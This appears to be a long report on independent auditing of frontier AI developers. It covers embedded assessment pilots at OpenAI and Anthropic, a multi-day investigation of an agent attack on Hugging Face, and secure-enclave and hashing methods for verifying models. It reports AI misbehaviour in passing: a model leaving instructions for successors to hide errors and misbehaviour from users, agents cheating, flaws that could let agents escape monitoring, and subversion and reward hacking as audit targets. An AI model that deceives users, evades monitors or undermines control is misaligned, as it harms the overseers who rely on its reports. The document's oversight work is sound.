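The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage co-founded, also planned pilots. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that the institute wanted to help bring about the first real audits without becoming a large auditor itself, and that its staff were building audit tools and working with companies on pilot projects. He named no companies, dates or terms, so the post is evidence of a plan, not of a completed audit. He listed practical questions that AVERI hoped to settle, such as whether to discuss training methods at the developer's offices and whether auditors should use the developer's laptops.

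AVERI's own independence would need to be examined in a pilot. Brundage used to work at OpenAI. The institute's funders include current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives, and no single donor provides most of its money. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested methods that auditors will need, and it came before the embedded assessments announced for OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra are at METR, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

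The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises, although OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. When the investigators questioned how the company had put together the data, it invited them back in early August. They then pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set. During the third visit, they discovered that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a stage of a project, and their report would have included that mistake if the investigation had ended after two days.

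OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators state at the top of their report that OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those they mention.

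They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Most auditors will feel the same pressure. An auditor with binding access would have less reason to worry, since the company would have to let the next auditor in.

The hardest problem was the amount of material. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 extremely long records of agents at work, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To read all the records during their six days on site, the three investigators would each have had to finish about 72 a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The software that sorted the messages was so bad at distinguishing two kinds of cheating that the investigators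 merged the categories. Greenblatt, who did most of the record analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He noted that the agents doing the reading were about as capable as the ones under investigation. If both had tended to excuse the same behaviour, the investigators might not have noticed.

The Decoder reports that METR has since called for such investigations to include the ability to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. This access would produce better evidence, but also more to review. Spending just one hour on each of the 1,300 records would take one person about 33 working weeks, or a team of three about 11 weeks. It would occupy the European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit for most of a week, if everyone in it could read such records.

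## Embedded assessment pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could stay at OpenAI only when the company invited them and examine only the dates it chose. Less than three weeks after they published their report, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. The pilots that followed are an early test of how much access developers will give when no law requires it.

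### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that AI companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would work inside the company "with access comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic expects them to be able to verify that it keeps its safety commitments.

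OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay the same day and promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (WXPR, 2026).

Both phrases are imprecise, because an employee's access depends on the job. An engineer who trains models can open files that a company lawyer cannot. But most employees can question a colleague without asking permission, and they hear about problems they would never have thought to ask about. A developer can't easily reproduce this kind of access by giving an outsider a list of files.

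Apollo Research wants evaluators to see all relevant data, logs and documents, even when the developer would prefer to hide something unfavourable. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in models. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, Steidley argues, outsiders need this kind of access to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

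On 22 September OpenAI published its own ideas about what assessors should do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document named four areas of work and seven principles. One area was OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would judge whether the evidence held up and whether training methods rewarded deception. They would also check whether the team had followed the conditions in the safety case, which is the part closest to an audit of the company rather than its models. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication.

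### Anthropic, Accenture and commercial ties

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Accenture will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive. Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic planned to announce more evaluators within weeks.

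The terms were less definite than the money. Anthropic acknowledged it was still working out many of the details and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The hardest questions, such as whether Accenture could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked, depend on those details.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks governments or a shared pool should provide the money in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions were that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them,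 and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

These conditions would allow Anthropic to pay an evaluator a fixed fee. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it helps companies and governments deploy AI and so may earn money from the models it assesses. A consultancy also hopes to keep its client, so it may write a less critical report even if the fee is fixed. The Illinois Act would not remove that pressure, because it does not stop a developer from choosing a different auditor the following year.

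Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would pay for the work themselves, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. These evaluators would receive no fee from Anthropic, but some doubts about their independence would remain. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It can have such ties without taking that funding, because people in a small field tend to know each other. Evaluators with different funders and social ties would be less likely to share a bias. ITPro reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once in the long term.

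### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessment. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits or research groups that evaluate models. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that sells tools for studying what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of the announcement, and Apollo and Transluce published their own terms.

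| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do a model's internals reveal during training? |
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | Unclear | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Unclear |
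| Access | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; test results; monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, with raw reasoning text; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff contact | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Unclear |
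| Payment | Unclear | METR says it takes no funding from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports, with possible redactions | Findings, with possible redactions | One report on released models only, with possible redactions | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

#### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is looking for subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the mechanisms that control it. The concern has some basis, as OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

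Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo can examine the first through training data and the rewards a model received. The second requires Apollo to test models itself, and the third requires records of what OpenAI's staff and agents did with the models. The fourth depends on the quality of the monitors and on whether the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour.

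Apollo could refute the third claim by finding a single counterexample, but it could not prove the claim by sampling. If it read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempt at subversion, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one record in 1,000 contains an attempt its reviewers would recognise, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. If OpenAI has a million such records, as many as 1,000 could still contain such an attempt. Apollo's report will therefore be more useful if it states how many records Apollo read and how it chose them than if it only calls the claim supported.

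#### METR and one training run

METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run and the agreed access, and can look for failures that OpenAI did not know about.

In October METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR also wrote that evaluators should ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

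From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research each send one researcher to study the software that monitors its internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several flaws that could have let agents escape monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The pilot suggests that even a short embedded assessment by two people can be worthwhile if the scope is narrow and the access is deep.

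#### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers score it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may use some of their own tools and tests on the available models, so they can look for behaviour that OpenAI's tests miss. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would bring the work closer to an audit.

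Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. The six-week pilot has about 30 working days before subtracting public holidays, so it should exceed the standard's 20-day guideline. If all four assessors used the standard, readers could compare their conditions directly instead of piecing them together from announcements that cover different points.

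Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its researchers will analyse the insides of models during training to help OpenAI monitor and debug its runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience". This may well make the models safer, but helping a developer find faults is a different job from telling the public about them.

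### How the pilots are meant to run

OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors. Apollo and Transluce give the clearest accounts of the terms, but a term that one of them describes may not apply to the other assessors.

Each assessment begins with an agreed scope, which for Apollo consists of particular claims, models and periods. Within that scope, OpenAI may withhold material because sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. UA.News reports these terms from Apollo's announcement. Some material can be both unfavourable and a trade secret, such as a training method that makes a model more deceptive, and an assessor who cannot see it will struggle to tell why OpenAI withheld it. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to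 give it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Security rules keep most of the material at OpenAI. Transluce's staff will work on site using OpenAI's devices, and Apollo's staff will also use OpenAI's equipment. In the summer exercise, the visiting researchers had an escort, and their devices never left the premises. These precautions are a reasonable response to companies' fear of leaks to rivals. But a company can often see what people do on devices it owns, so assessors may reveal which records they find suspicious. OpenAI and the assessors could agree in advance who may read the search logs and when.

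Transluce takes **disputes** first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If this does not work, Transluce can approach the committee directly. This lets an assessor bypass a manager who wants to hide a problem. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and Transluce's terms include no outside arbiter.

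**Discussions with employees** are more restricted. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), formal conversations must go on record. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

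OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team to prevent conflicts of interest, and can also screen them for security and confidentiality problems. The company has a legitimate interest in keeping out someone who is about to join a competitor, but it could use the same power to keep out a critic. Assessors should therefore publish how many of their proposed staff OpenAI rejected and why.

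Screening the assessors' staff does not address conflicts of interest between the organisations themselves. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's refusal may be a sign of independence, but readers of its findings would want to know whether a sale is still possible.

OpenAI receives reports before publication and can request redactions. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable and allow Apollo to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report and can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its findings. These terms are better than those of the summer exercise. In that exercise, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they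 could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

However, Transluce cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the risks of such models were the reason for much of the alarm in 2026. The committee will get the complete findings, but the public report will cover only released models.

### If an employee reports a problem

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor that her team switched off a monitor for two days because it was slowing down a training run. This hypothetical case shows how the rules work together.

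If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact, the assessor has to involve the company before asking her for details. The assessor can request permission to speak to her, but OpenAI will then know whom Apollo wants to interview and can probably guess why. She may decide to say nothing more.

If she is an approved contact, Apollo can hear her full account but cannot publish it on her word alone. Apollo may ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off on those dates. If OpenAI does, Apollo can report this as confirmed by the company. Apollo would be wise to ask for the underlying records too, since Anthropic discovered a mistake in one of its attestations only when METR asked for the evidence.

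If Apollo also found a two-day gap in the monitoring records, it could publish the gap as its own finding, without an attestation. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the monitor's name or a description of how it works, but could not object simply because the finding was embarrassing. Apollo could publish the finding only if the records were within the agreed scope. If the scope covered a different run, Apollo would have to ask for more access.

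If OpenAI refuses both the attestation and the records, Apollo can publish the refusal and say that it could not confirm continuous monitoring. It probably could not publish the engineer's account, so readers could not tell whether what OpenAI refused to confirm was true.

Requiring confirmation makes sense because the engineer may not know that a second monitor was running, and an auditor who published her mistake would harm both OpenAI and the audit. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true account out of the report if no accessible record confirms it. Apollo could reduce this problem by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined. Twenty refusals in thirty requests would be more worrying than one, although a single refusal could still concern the most important fact.

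### The dismissal of three researchers

An engineer would also have to consider whether she could lose her job for speaking to an assessor. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators.

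Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

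OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

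The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI did not identify the information it believed the researchers had mishandled, and the researchers say they received no written reasons. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, though for less than METR had proposed.

Whoever is right, if a company's main contact with an auditor can lose his job over how he communicated with that auditor, and his colleagues do not know what he did wrong, cautious employees will probably say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Assessors could also interview many employees, so that nobody could easily work out who said what.

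### Short of an employee's access

Critics argue the November terms do not deliver what Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, calling it "not comparable" to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She thinks interviews help outsiders find their blind spots.

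Access to messages would matter for similar reasons. An assessor who reads what engineers wrote on the day a test failed will see what they thought before anyone prepared an official explanation. Messages also contain legal advice, personal matters and secrets about unrelated projects, so OpenAI has good reasons not to share them all. A compromise could resemble the managed access used in chemical weapons inspections. Assessors would choose a few dates and channels connected with a training run, and OpenAI would show them everything except personal and legal material.

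The assessors' choice of questions is also narrow. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In its September document, OpenAI had proposed a version of this check, in which assessors would examine whether teams followed the conditions in a safety case. Transluce will see safety case documents, but its task is to assess the quality of OpenAI's tests, and a company with excellent tests could still release a model that failed them.

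The omission of past incidents is also hard to justify. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. No court has tested that allegation yet. An assessor with access to OpenAI's incident records could have examined it independently, and METR's proposal might have allowed this.

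Mother Jones objects more broadly that an assessment is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what assessors may investigate. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but Korbak and Balesni make a similar point. Balesni recalled colleagues negotiating with outside auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

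OpenAI replies that the access is deep where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would use some of the most sensitive tools and models available to OpenAI's researchers. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet approved, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally.

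The assessors defend the pilots as a beginning. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, and considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. thezvi is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act, but notes that the company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

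The critics are right that this is less access than an employee has. Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 should provide some evidence of whether it is a step towards that level, because OpenAI has said it intends to give broader access. If the terms are much the same as in December, it will be harder to describe the first phase as a step towards more access.

### Apollo's complaint in December

The first serious dispute came within three weeks of the announcement. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the agreed access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), he complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training".

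Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks were still under way. Chen said that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae reports that the dispute was over that run's reinforcement learning stage.

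Both descriptions could be accurate, since one very large run may contain an enormous amount of evidence and still be only one part of one model's training. Apollo could learn a good deal from it about whether training rewarded subversion, and something about whether monitors would detect subversion. Apollo would still lack most of the evidence for its third claim, because the run would not show what other models had done while OpenAI's staff were using them.

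Apollo had planned to work in two stages, and OpenAI may have meant the training run only as a start. But OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo more than one model in the first stage ("selected public and unreleased models"). OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement it considered wrong. Neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gap is. If Apollo kept a list of each request and its outcome, as Transluce plans to publish, it could show outsiders the size of the gap.

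In a memo, Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient, and they expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Readers would learn little about OpenAI's models from such a report, but they would learn which evidence the company withheld from an assessor it had chosen and whose contacts it had approved. Apollo's report has no set date, and Transluce's six weeks began only in December.

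## Trying out secure access and audit tools

The assessors at OpenAI work on the company's premises and equipment, which protects its secrets but means they must rely on the company to show them the genuine material. An auditor needs to examine weights, code or data without being able to take them away, and the developer must not be able to substitute something safer. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that has seen them may train a model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

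### Vetted people and supervised queries

The simplest protections limit who sees confidential information and where they see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest running background checks on auditors and dividing the most sensitive information among them, so that nobody holds all of it. They also point to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential papers but takes no part in decisions that the papers could influence. In an audit, one vetted person could read the training recipe on site and tell colleagues only whether it matches the developer's claim.

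Charnock and colleagues would also record which files each visitor opened. With supervised queries, the developer runs the auditor's analysis and returns only the result.

These measures protect the developer much better than the auditor. A developer that runs the auditor's queries could answer them with a different model. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests, but a company laptop doesn't prevent either.

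### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. An audit in an enclave would run roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns a secret number into it. The chip uses this number to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature.
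2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key for its memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the computer calculates its hash, or digital fingerprint. The chip signs a report listing the hashes.
4. The developer and the auditor each ask for a report that includes a random number they have just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. They compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use.
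5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Both approve the code that will run.
6. The enclave runs the tests, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Engineers call the signed report an attestation, but it comes from a chip and is not the written statement that a developer gives an auditor.

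A hash is useful only if the auditor knows which software it stands for. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to build the software from public code in a way that lets anyone rebuild exactly the same file. The auditor still has to trust the lowest layers, which the chip's manufacturer keeps secret. Privacy also depends on the manufacturer and the cloud company not colluding.

The developer may not want to show the auditor all the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out lines, while software in the enclave confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list. None of the functions on the list can send data out.

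### Three enclave trials

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran a trial with the UK institute and Anthropic (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). In 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge (*Attestable Audits*). On 27 August 2026, Google announced a pilot with one of its own commercial models (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

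| | 2024 trial | 2025 prototype | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model from 2019 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished |
| Tests | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished prompts, mostly about harmful content |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip (GPU) | Ordinary processors | One NVIDIA H100 |
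| Published time or cost | 28 minutes from start to finish | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | None |

In the 2024 trial, moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent almost all of the other 27 minutes preparing, reviewing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call. At the same pace, an auditor who changed the test twenty times would need more than nine hours. Enclaves are therefore better suited to a fixed set of tests than to open investigation, in which auditors choose each test based on earlier results.

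Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. GPT-2 and the biology questions were stand-ins, so no real secrets were at risk. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach its main goal of protecting two organisations' actual confidential material.

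The Cambridge prototype was slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second, so 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours. A GPU without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but it is about 48 times when calculated from their own prices. The lower figure matches the cost of ordinary processors without an enclave. The researchers expect GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

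NVIDIA claims that its enclaves slow the H100 by less than 5%. The 2024 and 2026 trial teams both quote that figure, but neither published its own measurement. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much an enclave would add to the price of auditing a frontier model.

In Google's pilot, both sides had information to protect. The research institute AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately used its own prompts. According to OpenMined, neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

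Trask and colleagues acknowledge shortcomings in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only public functions was too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of the code. Outsiders also could not rebuild exact copies of part of the operating system. Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that signed and verified the enclave's report, so in principle it could have misled AVERI without the chip manufacturer's help. There is no sign that it did, but the pilot would not have reassured an auditor who distrusted Google.

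The pilot also protected only a narrow kind of access. AVERI sent prompts and read replies, as it could have through an ordinary API, but the enclave kept them private. An auditor who wanted to study the model's internals would have to get each analysis approved as well.

Larger models would be harder to audit this way. The pilot's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model had at most 40 billion weights if all of it was stored there at two bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such chips to hold them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model, so auditors and developers would need to run separate tests on a cluster of enclaves.

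None of the reports on the three trials describes an attempt to cheat, so the trials show only that people can complete the procedure. A dry run with swapped models or altered software could test whether the auditors would notice.

### Comparing fingerprints at Larkfield

The fictional developer Larkfield tested one checkpoint, trained it for nine more days and released the result. Hashes can expose the difference between the tested and released models if Larkfield runs both the tests and its public service in enclaves, following a simplified version of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol.

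During the tests, the enclave calculates the hash of the weights, which begins 7c41. It signs a statement linking this hash to the test code, the questions and the score of 12 out of 100. Larkfield puts the statement in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. When Larkfield launches its service, each server hashes the weights once as it starts, as *Trusted Model Environment* also proposes, and stops if the hash is different.

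The auditor then poses as a customer and sends a question with a random number. The server returns its answer and a signed report containing the random number and the hash. If the hash is 7c41, the model that answered has the same weights as the one the auditor tested. SHA-256, the common hashing method, has 2^256 possible results, so two different files are extremely unlikely to have the same hash by chance.

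If Larkfield had loaded the later model without the automatic stop, the auditor would have seen a different hash, perhaps b09e. A mismatch is much harder to interpret than a match, because changing a single weight alters the hash as thoroughly as nine days of training. Developers also often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, which also changes the hash. Schnabl and colleagues would have an enclave make the compressed copy and sign a statement linking its hash to the original's. This would prove where the copy came from, but not that it behaved like the original. In their tests, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though part of the gap came from different limits on text length.

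Even a matching hash verifies only the weights. Larkfield could leave 7c41 unchanged but switch off a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes separate hashes for the serving code and for the settings for steering the model, selecting its words and filtering its output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an outside verifier compare such hashes, including one for the prompt template, with a public list of approved versions.

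The auditor also learns only about the servers that answered. If 2% of Larkfield's answers came from a different model and the auditor checked 100 at random, it would have about an 87% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that Larkfield can't recognise the auditor and treat its questions differently. The check would not cover a model that only Larkfield's employees used.

A match also does not make the tests any better. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do well on test data its developer knew in advance and badly on new data of the same kind, even when cryptography guarantees that it is the same model. The paper recommends test data that is independent of the model and its training. Enclaves help by hiding the test questions, but auditors still need to replace the questions if the developer learns too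 many of them.

Finally, the auditor has to trust whatever calculated the hash. Without an enclave, a program on Larkfield's server could print 7c41 regardless of what was running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the check could work without enclaves but would be easier to fake. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that each side can choose which result to trust. But the weights would then be in more places, and one broken enclave could leak them.

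### Proving which training run produced a model

The auditor could not tell from matching hashes how Larkfield made the model. Larkfield might claim it had removed hacking instructions from the training data. A proof of training would link the finished weights to a particular run on particular data.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes rerunning part of the training and comparing the resulting weights with the developer's. For a long run, Larkfield could save a checkpoint after each stretch of training and publish its hash, along with hashes of the data and code used. The auditor would later pick some stretches at random and repeat the training from the checkpoint before each one. If Larkfield had described the stretch correctly, the result should match the next checkpoint. But different chips can round numbers differently, so the auditor would have to reproduce the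 original set-up closely or accept small differences that a cheat might exploit.

Suppose there are 1,000 equal stretches and Larkfield has lied about 50 of them. If the auditor reruns 50, it has about a 93% chance of catching at least one false stretch. If Larkfield lied about only one, the chance falls to 5%. Rerunning 50 stretches would also use 5% of the original computing power, or about $5 million for a run that cost $100 million. That is several times Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate for a whole AAL-2 audit.

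A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the rerun by letting the developer prove mathematically that a calculation followed the agreed rules, without revealing the data or the weights. Brundage and colleagues consider the technique promising but too inefficient to be practical at scale. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves even for checking a model's answers, which takes far less computing than training.

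Neither method rules out that Larkfield also trained another model. To rule that out, the auditor would need an account of how the company used all its chips.

### Detecting changes to internal models

A model in internal use may change more often than a public one, and an outsider can't test it by posing as a customer. Change detection would start with an approved list of hashes for the weights, instructions, filters and tools. Software on each server would compare what was running with the list and record every change in a log that nobody could edit undetected. An unapproved change would alert the auditor, and in Brundage and colleagues' scheme the earlier audit conclusion would be suspended until somebody had reviewed the change.

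The company may worry that this software would reveal too much or give intruders a way in. Brundage and colleagues suggest a data diode, a device that lets information out but no commands in. It could regularly send a small, agreed message, for example that a data centre is still running an audited model and not training a new one.

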